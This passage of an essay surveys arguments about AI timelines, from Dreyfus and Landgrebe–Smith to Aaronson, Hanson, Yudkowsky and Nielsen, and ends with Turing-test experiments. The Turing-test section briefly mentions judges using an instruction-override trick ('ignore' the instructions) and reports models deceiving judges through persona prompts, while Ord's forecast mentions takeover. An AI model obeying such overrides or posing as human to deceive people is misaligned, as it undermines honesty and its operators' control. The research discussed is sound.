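Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, made a more general argument in a 1965 RAND Corporation report that compared AI research to alchemy, and later in a 1972 book. The programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Even if a programmer wrote down all the facts, the program would still need a rule for deciding which ones matter in the present situation. That rule would have exceptions, so the program would need another rule to say when it applies, and so on without end. People avoid this regress,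 Dreyfus thought, because they are already involved in the situation. They have bodies, needs and habits, so what matters stands out to them without a rule. *Will AI Succeed?*, a survey of the debate that takes the "yes" side, therefore classes his argument as a biological objection to AI rather than a mathematical one.

For decades the main reply was to write more rules. The best-known attempt, the Cyc project, began in 1984. Its staff entered millions of common-sense statements by hand but, much as Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus would have predicted, did not produce a program that could hold an open conversation.

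Language models provided a much better reply to Bar-Hillel, although their developers wrote no such rules. During training, a model adjusts billions of numerical parameters to predict the next word in a great many texts. Because those texts reflect how big things are, the model can learn that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. Bar-Hillel was wrong that nobody could supply the sort of encyclopedia that he rightly said a translator needs.

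Dreyfus's argument has held up better, because he was criticising software made of explicit rules, and the failure of that approach is evidence for his view. In the 1980s he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, recognised that the objection might not apply to neural networks, which learn from examples. They doubted that a network would generalise from those examples as people do unless it shared human needs and a human body. Fluent conversation by machines is evidence against that doubt where talk is concerned, but weaker evidence about situations unlike anything in the training data. Bar-Hillel died in 1975 and Dreyfus in 2017, so neither saw the chatbots that now test their arguments.

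### Whether anyone can model a conversation

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus wrote about the methods of their day. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that no method can work. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for what amounts to human-level AI. Their argument has four steps:

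1. No mathematical model can describe how people behave in dialogue.
2. Therefore no computer program can implement such a model.
3. A machine must be able to emulate human dialogue to have AGI.
4. Therefore there can be no AGI.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, for which they give three reasons. One is that dialogue doesn't fit the kinds of models mathematicians have. Many models of random processes assume the Markov property, that what happens next depends only on the present state. Dialogue lacks this property because a remark may depend on something said an hour before. Dialogues also lack the stable, repeating statistical patterns found in road traffic and electricity consumption.

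Their second reason is that conversation varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough examples to train a machine. Their third is that a person's answer to a remark depends on how they interpret it, and recordings contain the remarks but not the interpretations. The data therefore lacks the link that a machine most needs to learn.

Landgrebe and Smith also ruled out reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. That works for the board game Go because a computer can work out the score, but a conversation has no winner to base a score on.

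The systems of 2019 made this view look plausible. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had talked with 660 million users, according to its developers, but Landgrebe and Smith judged that its bland and increasingly incoherent replies would immediately reveal it as a machine. They also noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, had correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions, such as which US state is the largest by land area.

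GPT-2 was an early member of the family of models that later powered ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The later models used far more data and computing power, and their success contradicts all three reasons, if those are read as claims about producing dialogue. A language model calculates the probability of the next word from all the preceding text it can take in, often many pages, so it can handle dialogue that depends on more than the last remark. The data developers could collect turned out to be enough for fluent talk on almost any subject, and nobody had to supply the missing interpretations. Developers also found a substitute for winning by training a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and using its predictions as the score.

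Landgrebe and Smith (2023) still hold to their conclusion in *Why machines do not understand*. They accept that a language model's output "can be very convincing" when a question resembles the material it learned from, but say that with unfamiliar input it invents journal articles and even valleys in Switzerland. Their main argument is now about meaning. People intend something when they speak, but writing preserves only a trace of that intention in the pattern of the words. A model captures only this pattern, and a human reader puts the meaning back. They compare calling this "understanding" to defining flight as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and shouting that one is flying.

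They may be right about that, but the forecast was only about whether a machine could interpret complex texts and hold a dialogue. In 2019 they expressly set aside the question of whether machines could be conscious. Their paper *There is no general AI*, which makes the same case, lists two conditions for passing the Turing test: the machine must respond appropriately to the variety of human dialogue, and it must "display a human-like personality and intentions". A machine can display a personality without having one, as a language model does when it follows a persona prompt, a set of instructions about which human character to play, such as a bored nineteen-year-old.

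However, a machine that passes a short test does not refute step 4, because the 2019 paper rejects passing the test as Turing set it in 1950 as a useful criterion for AGI. To refute step 4, a machine would have to talk about anything, without the other person making allowances for it.

Their later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, bases the first step on a wider claim about complex systems, such as the weather, the economy and the brain. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

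The most thorough reply is *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* by Rapaport (2023), a colleague at the same university. He points out that the book shows at most that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model". To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no other type could exist, and they do not. Rapaport also thinks they tend to treat incomplete lists as complete. For example, they name three kinds of logic that a computer can handle, and he adds three more. He notes too that they nearly define a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively, which would make their conclusion true by definition.

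Rapaport then asks why an intelligent machine would need an exact model of the brain. He distinguishes emulation, in which a machine goes through the same internal steps as a person, from simulation, in which it only has to produce the same results. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car only needs to be about as safe as they are. Similarly, an intelligent machine only needs to perform somewhere within the range of human ability.

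Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say their claim is that present mathematics cannot adequately model any complex system, even a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem. They compare what machines can do with a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather. But partial forecasts are useful, so the comparison supports Rapaport's view. A conversing machine also has an easier job than a forecaster, because it only has to say something a person might have said. It can do that without predicting what a particular person will say next, which may well be impossible.

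The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". According to its publicity, the book shows how these arguments already apply to models such as ChatGPT. The claim that machines have no will or intentions of their own holds up best, and it is hard to test in a typed conversation.

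### Unanswered prerequisite questions

In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) accepted that a Singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics and might one day happen. But he was not convinced that it was near, even if "near" meant before 2300.

Aaronson's most important reason came from his own field, theoretical computer science. Researchers there can often state a problem perfectly clearly and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question they would have to answer first. Human-level AI raised many such questions, and researchers could not answer those either. In that situation, an honest answer about how long the original problem will take has to be hedged. He noted that before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, even the best mathematicians could not say anything useful about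 how far off a proof was.

He also drew on his experience of trying, at twelve, to write a program that would pass the Turing test. He finished the part that split sentences into words but got stuck on the part meant to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. Later he worked on robot football and machine learning, and concluded that AI was making exciting progress but still had a very long way to go. He saw no support in the history of science for the idea that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its final goal within our lifetimes. If forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would say that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", with an obvious potential for surprises along the way.

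Aaronson's other reasons do less to support a date. He argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal. He also cited the Doomsday Argument, which holds that we should not assume we live at the beginning of a long human history. Finally, he disputed Vinge's idea that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to us. Above a fairly low threshold, he argued, any computer can simulate any other, only faster or slower. If a mind were ten thousand times as fast as ours, we might therefore still be able to follow history, but only "in extreme slow motion".

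Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that AI was far away. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who does not know the solution, whether the solution is five years off or a hundred. His examples were aeroplanes and atomic energy, which he said looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached by centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

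These objections are strong because Aaronson's guess expresses little of the uncertainty that his main argument supports. If nobody can tell how far away conversing machines are, he could not know that they were centuries away. He has since retracted the estimate.

In *Aaronson on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) criticised the post on different grounds. He agreed that hand-coded AI was very hard and far off, and that its arrival need not end poverty or despotism. But he expected whole brain emulation (running a scanned copy of a particular brain on a computer) to work within about half a century. He also thought that study could considerably reduce our ignorance about the future, and that few good academics attempted it because most found the subject silly.

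Language models succeeded without answers to Aaronson's prerequisite questions, much as they avoided the complexity brake, and the program he could not write at twelve now exists. Their success contradicts the premise that science has to answer the easier questions first, and it supports his parenthetical remark about surprises. It does not directly contradict his doubts about the Singularity, because a machine that answers questions well might still fall short of the wider abilities he had in mind.

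### Progress measured by subfield

Of the arguments for a long wait in this group, only Hanson's can be used to calculate dates. He worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in the summer of 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous twenty years his old field had covered about 5–10% of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

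Over the next five years he asked other researchers with about twenty years in a field the same question. He asked them to judge the field as people had conceived it at the start, so that nobody could redefine it around its successes.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/*f* years, of which twenty have gone:

years left = 20/*f* − 20

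An answer of 10% therefore leaves 180 years to go and an answer of 5% leaves 380. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries comes from these figures. The table applies the formula to most of the answers he collected.

| Field | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability methods | 2012 | 5–10% | None | 2192 to 2392 |
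| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| Early vision | 2014 | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 2196 |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 2396 |
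| Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5990 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* combines Hanson's answers into a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. A single answer of 5% in 2012 gives the same date. The estimate also depends on the assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Hanson forecast two to four centuries without brain emulation. With it, he forecast "within a century or so", about twice as long as he had allowed in 2008. In the same feature, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines as intelligent and as conscious as people to take well over a hundred years.

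The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose instead that the pace doubles every *d* years, and did so during the twenty years that the researcher looked back on. Then

years left = *d* × log₂(1 + (2^(20/*d*) − 1)/*f*) − 20

| Pace of progress | Years left after covering 5% | Years left after covering 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
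| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 |

The same answer of 5% in 2012 can thus imply human-level ability in 2392, 2080, 2051 or 2033. To researchers in the field, twenty years of slow progress would look much the same in all four cases, except for whether the later years felt faster. Of the nine people in Hanson's sample who commented on that, four said progress was speeding up, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing down.

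A larger survey suggests that Hanson's choice to ask veterans affected his result. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers what fraction of the distance their subfield had covered since they joined it. The 107 usable answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Answers from the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield imply 142 years, while those from the 69 with less than ten years imply 24. AI Impacts suggests that either most of the progress was recent, so the veterans' averages include many slow years, or newcomers overrate what they have just seen. In the survey, 67% said that progress was accelerating, which favours the first explanation.

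Assuming a constant pace of progress, Claire Cardie's answer of 20% in 2013 put human-level language processing around 2093, and Henry Kautz's answer of 10% in 2016 put it around 2196. In 2014 Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, thought that machines still had far to go on deeper question answering. Less than ten years later, chatbots were answering open-ended questions for a mass audience. Whether or not they had reached human level at every language task, they had advanced much further toward it than a constant pace would allow.

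Language models also undermine the practice of measuring progress separately in each subfield. Translation, summarising and question answering had been distinct specialities with their own methods, but one kind of model improved all of them at once. The estimates for robotics may hold up better, since a machine can learn little about gripping an object from text. Slow progress in robotics would delay human-level AI in the full sense, but not software that converses. An older doubt is whether "5% of the way" means anything when nobody knows the route. Dreyfus made the point in 1965, remarking that by AI researchers' standards, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

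Hanson gives a more general reason for patience, independent of the percentages, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argues that the current AI boom looks much like earlier ones from the outside. If progress does not come in large lumps, and we have no good idea how close we are, we have good reason to doubt that human-level AI is only five years away. The first condition is the weak one, because the arrival of general-purpose language models was a fairly large lump.

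## The case that nobody can give a date

Kurzweil's date of 2045 and Aaronson's "many more centuries" both depend on an opinion about how much work remained on something nobody yet knew how to build. Other writers think neither man had grounds for such an opinion. They accept that human-level AI may come, and some fear it may come soon, but they deny that anyone can tell when.

### Why ignorance feels like distance

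Eliezer Yudkowsky aimed his 2008 comment under *The Singularity Is Far* at Aaronson, but it also counts against Kurzweil. He wrote that Moore's law doesn't help predict a date that depends on fundamental breakthroughs. People then have poor information about whether the date is near or far, even though not knowing how to build something feels like knowing that it is far off. Yudkowsky contrasted AI with building a star out of hydrogen atoms, which physicists understand well enough to be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut. Nobody understood intelligence well enough to be that sure there was no shortcut to AI.

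Aaronson replied in the same thread that atomic energy was a bad example. He said physicists in the 1930s quickly understood that a bomb was feasible, but only by turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory, as Niels Bohr put it. The main thing they didn't know was that the United States would enter the war and do it. He also objected to Yudkowsky's talk of a "key" to AI. He thought AI was more like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys". If so, a long estimate is safer, since researchers are unlikely to find them all in a few years.

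Yudkowsky gave better historical evidence in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which cites two wrong forecasts by people who were among the best placed to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

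Yudkowsky picked these cases because they ended in a surprise, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. Measuring how often experts make this mistake would require a list of everything they have called remote, including technologies that still are, such as commercial fusion power. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a technology can look as remote to experts two years before it arrives as it did decades earlier, and the two stories support that. Fermi's forecast was also a smaller mistake than it looks, because it left a 10% chance of success, and anyone who heard it and planned as if the chance were zero made a larger one.

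### Why no agreed warning should be expected

The title of Yudkowsky's essay refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because people look to each other to see whether it is acceptable to be alarmed. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows at the same time that they can leave without looking foolish.

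Yudkowsky predicts that there will be many signs of AI progress but no clear warning that everyone recognizes, for several reasons. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how close it is by what they know themselves. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools, which improve quickly. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field could barely do with neural networks to become a week's work for one graduate, and the most common answer was five years. When a machine achieves something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. They did so with chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Yudkowsky thinks they were largely right.

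Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. Like Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, these take common sense to understand, in this case to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. Yudkowsky argued that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years should not be confident about what will be impossible in thirty. That is a little too strong, because a total can be easier to predict than its parts, as Kurzweil argued with his comparison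 to a gas, though the panel had not offered a model of the total.

A reader's comment under the essay compares this sort of uncertainty to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the successful one, the expected wait is twenty more rolls. A forecaster who always says "twenty" is therefore correct, but can't warn anyone that the 1 is about to come up. If each year were such a roll, the old joke that AI is always twenty years away would be a correct forecast.

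The prediction that nobody would agree on a warning sign has held up so far. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* the month before argued that current systems already count as artificial general intelligence. Ord would set a higher standard, but he thinks the claim is already debatable. But opinion has moved further than Yudkowsky expected. Ord writes that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected artificial general intelligence in ten to twenty years, and that many people with "long" timelines now expect it in that time. Yudkowsky was also wrong to assume in 2017 that an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" would be a general intelligence. Many people now find chatbots smart to talk to and still disagree about how far away human-level AI is.

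### Nielsen's calculation

Michael Nielsen turned this general doubt into numbers. People had told him with utter certainty that the Singularity was nonsense, and others had told him with similar certainty that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. He wanted to know which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. In his chain from human-level computers (A) through rapid self-improvement (B) to an unrecognisable world (C), each step requires the one before, so

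p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Here p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. The formula multiplies the chance that A happens by the fraction of those cases in which B follows, then by the fraction of those in which C follows.

Nielsen proposes limits for a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable enthusiast, and a narrower range for someone moderate. He does not argue for a particular value of any of the three.

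| Person | A within 100 years | B, if A happens | C, if B happens | Singularity within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Most enthusiastic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen is most struck by the bottom of the range, a chance of one in 500. He thinks even that small chance is "edging into the realm of a serious possibility" for an event of this size. To get that low, a person has to take an extreme position on all three steps.

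Nielsen would have a hard time taking seriously anyone who gave human-level AI within a century a probability of 0.01. To be that sure, he argues, a person would need a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with what computers do, and he didn't think anyone had one. He thinks even Roger Penrose, the physicist who suggested that intelligence may depend on quantum effects in the brain, would admit that his reasoning was speculative. Nielsen considers a probability of 0.99 just as overconfident, because some unknown physical effect might turn out to be essential and very hard to engineer, and because civilisation has at least a few per cent chance of suffering a major setback within a century. As a warning, he cites a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

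### Is a wide range a finding?

These arguments may rule out 0.01 and 0.99, but Nielsen's limits are 0.1 and 0.9, and he doesn't justify those separately. If the chance of a setback were a few per cent, the probability could be about 0.97. If the limits for A were 0.03 and 0.97, and the others stayed the same, the range for the Singularity would run from 0.06% to 79%. The top barely moves, but the bottom falls by more than two-thirds, so the "one in 500" figure is mostly a result of choosing round numbers.

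The sceptic's low estimate also depends on how many steps one lists. If Nielsen had divided his chain into four steps and given the extra one a probability of 0.1, his sceptic would have ended up at 0.02%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that someone who refuses to give any step a high probability can make almost anything look nearly impossible by listing enough steps. Its example is Donald Trump's nomination in 2016. In late March, prediction markets gave him a 75% chance, which implied about 80% for winning enough delegates and then 90% for getting through the convention. Both figures might have sounded overconfident on their own.

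In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's other objection, that a forecaster has to judge each later step as if all the earlier ones had already happened. A sceptic who gives A a probability of 0.1 must therefore estimate the probability of B in a world where A happened and the sceptic's view of AI was probably wrong. That makes 0.1 for B harder to defend, though someone may have separate reasons for thinking that clever machines will not improve themselves quickly. The bottom of Nielsen's range is therefore less reasonable than he suggests.

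A more basic objection is that very low probabilities usually don't require deep insight. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says that a new company will be the next Google. Anyone can put the chance of that far below 1% without studying the company, because there are huge numbers of start-ups and almost none become Google. Nielsen's argument works only if AI has no comparable track record to start from.

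Karnofsky finds several comparisons that disagree. Counting all the centuries humans have existed, and assuming as many to come, gives odds of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 that this is the most important one. But this century also comes at the very start of AI research and after two centuries in which the world economy grew more than in all earlier history, so it is unlikely to be an average century. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, calls such disputes "reference class tennis", since each side can always reply with another comparison. He says that under total uncertainty, as with the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?", the right probability is 50%. But giving 50% to each of Nielsen's three steps, instead of to the Singularity as a single question, yields 12.5%.

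Nielsen's range of 0.2% to 73% is a fairly modest finding about other people's confidence. It gives good grounds for dismissing anyone who is certain either way, but it isn't a forecast, because no outcome could show it was wrong. Each reasonable person is supposed to choose a number within the range, so someone who answers with the whole range hasn't given their own estimate.

### "Uncertainty in the exponent"

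Aaronson's own experience shows how this modesty can go wrong. In a 2009 video conversation with Yudkowsky, transcribed in *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, the two disagreed mainly about when machines far smarter than people would arrive. Yudkowsky expected them within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Aaronson said that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable, then explained that he only meant that his "uncertainty is in the exponent". It could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

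Yudkowsky replied that someone truly that ignorant should expect AI to take about as long again as it had already taken, which meant another 50 or 60 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Aaronson answered that he did not literally consider all exponents equally likely, which is impossible because the probabilities would not add up to one. Yudkowsky then suggested that 5,000 years was a feeling of extreme difficulty converted into a number. Aaronson, who had given the figure as a game, said that was basically correct.

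We can see what went wrong by writing down several opinions he might have held in 2009. The two spreads below give each tenfold range the same probability, so 100 to 1,000 years is as likely as 1,000 to 10,000.

| Opinion in 2009 | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 100 years | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3,000 years | 0% | 0% | 3,000 |
| Spread from 100 to 100,000 years | 0% | 0% | About 3,200 |
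| Spread from 10 to 100,000 years | 8% | 25% | 1,000 |
| About as long again as since 1956 | 27% | 65% | 53 |

A spread from 100 to 100,000 years is close to what Aaronson described. For anyone alive in 2009, it is no different from being certain that nothing will happen, even though the thousandfold range looks extremely humble, because all the uncertainty is about the distant future. Lowering the minimum to ten years gives a 25% chance within a century, though the median date is still a thousand years away. Someone with that opinion could honestly say "probably not for a very long time" and still have good reason to prepare.

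The last row puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at *m*/(53 + *m*). This is close to a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success on the next attempt after *N* failures. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's formula to AI. After 64 years without human-level AI, the formula gives a 1 in 66 chance of achieving it in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

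Davidson thinks this is too high, because the formula assumes that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. He prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which gives 4% by 2036. He then accounts for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power, which allows more attempts each year, and arrives at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. These figures deliberately ignore everything known about how AI works, so he intends them only as a starting point for a forecast.

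Davidson's calculation also shows that the decades of failure prove little. He found that a person could get much below 5% by 2036 only by believing, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Aaronson's reason for his estimate was that AI researchers were competing with a billion years of evolution. That is a reason to think the problem is hard, but it again raises Yudkowsky's question of whether anyone knew how hard it was.

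### Aaronson's retraction

By December 2023 Aaronson no longer defended the estimate. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls that in 2009 he believed he was already being radically uncertain. He thinks he was right that no reliable trend led to human-level AI by a particular date, but wrong to place the burden of proof "only on those saying a dramatic change would happen". He compares that mistake to the way most of the world reacted to COVID in early 2020.

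Aaronson also defends his failure to predict this progress. Neural networks kept getting better as developers made them larger, whereas Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key. Hardly any experts foresaw the improvement, and Kurzweil, who came closest, gave dates so precise that Aaronson could not believe Kurzweil had a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle from which he should have predicted it.

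That is a fair defence of his failure to predict language models, but he only needed to leave some room for a method he hadn't thought of. In 2014 it occurred to him that training a chatbot on all the text on the Internet should produce something far better than the chatbots of the time. This was roughly the right method, but he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it. Much like the students in the smoke-filled room, he dismissed the idea because nobody else seemed to be pursuing it.

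Aaronson wonders whether he should stop making predictions. That would spare him some embarrassment, but his plans would still depend on forecasts, as everyone's do, even if he refused to state them. His 2008 post partly explained why he had chosen not to spend his life worrying about the Singularity, a choice that makes more sense if the Singularity is centuries away.

Ord states his uncertainty and then plans for the whole range of possible dates. His median date is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), he says the best short summary is "We don't know". He worries that a government minister who hears this will feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient.

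He compares the minister to the mayor of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, because there may well be time to finish them.

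## Has software reached human-level conversation?

Researchers can test whether software converses like a person by letting people question it, though nobody can check a date for the Singularity yet. Since 2025, language models have matched people in tests where ordinary judges chat for a few minutes, provided that someone first tells the models what sort of person to imitate. Whether they can pass a longer test is still unknown. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which expert judges question a current model for hours, which is roughly the test Kurzweil and Kapor bet on.

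### Contests before language models

For decades the best-known public Turing test was the Loebner Prize. According to *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (Biever, 2023), it ended after 2019 because its founder, Hugh Loebner, had died and the money had run out. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, so the contest never tested the programs most likely to have won it.

In 2014 Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, and 10 of 30 judges took it for a human. Warwick took his pass mark from Turing's 1950 forecast that judges would be wrong 30 per cent of the time by about 2000. Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* that Turing offered this figure as a prediction,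 not as the standard for passing. When Aaronson asked the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, it replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. It also said a camel might have three legs. Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, agreed that the contest's conditions had made its task easier and that there had been no scientific breakthrough.

Kurzweil stood to gain from an early pass, but Goostman's could not have won him his bet. The bet requires two hours of questions for each candidate, and Goostman failed a question about a shoebox.

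Language models did much better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with one witness, either a person or a program. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. GPT-4 came close to real people, but judges recognised real people as human more often. In this two-party format, judges could not compare a person and a program directly.

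### Five minutes with a machine and a person

Jones and Bergen (2026) made that comparison in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their results as a preprint in 2025 and published the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness.

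The judge saw a split screen with two chats, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the judge had to pick the human, say how confident they were and give a reason. The programs waited before replying, and waited longer when messages were longer, so that their speed would not reveal which chat was with a machine. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and a typical conversation was eight messages long.

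Jones and Bergen tested two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two sets of instructions. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also described the rules and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. To check that judges were paying attention, they also tested ELIZA and the older GPT-4o, which had only the plain prompt.

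The table gives each program's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it over the real person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the program 50% of the time. The last column comes from a later experiment with fifteen-minute games.

| Program | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
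| GPT-5, persona | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |

With the persona, both models passed, in the sense that judges could not reliably pick out the human. Inattentive judges would also have produced scores near 50%, but ELIZA's low score shows that these judges could spot a weak program.

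Turing's 1950 forecast was easier to meet. If judges are right at most 70% of the time, the machine's win rate is at least 30%. Even with the plain prompt, both models reached that overall, though they fell just short with the student judges. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, reached 27% with the Prolific judges, so a win rate near 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how good the judges were.

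Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected if they could not tell it from a person. They evidently noticed some difference but misjudged which one was human. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did. If so, the scores could change quickly as people get used to how chatbots write, even if the chatbots stay the same.

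The persona prompt also complicates the result. Jones and Bergen argue that it doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is fair as a point about the model's abilities. But the plain prompt already gave the models the goal and much of the background that the human witnesses had, and they still failed against the students. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The human witnesses weren't given a persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

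### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective.

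That last finding goes against Kapor, who expected a judge to catch the machine by asking about life in a body. Jones and Bergen attribute it to how much people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, which gives a model plenty to imitate. The finding is not decisive, since few judges in a five-minute chat will follow such a question very far. Asking what the wind felt like, where the witness was standing, who else was there and what that person said later would be a different test.

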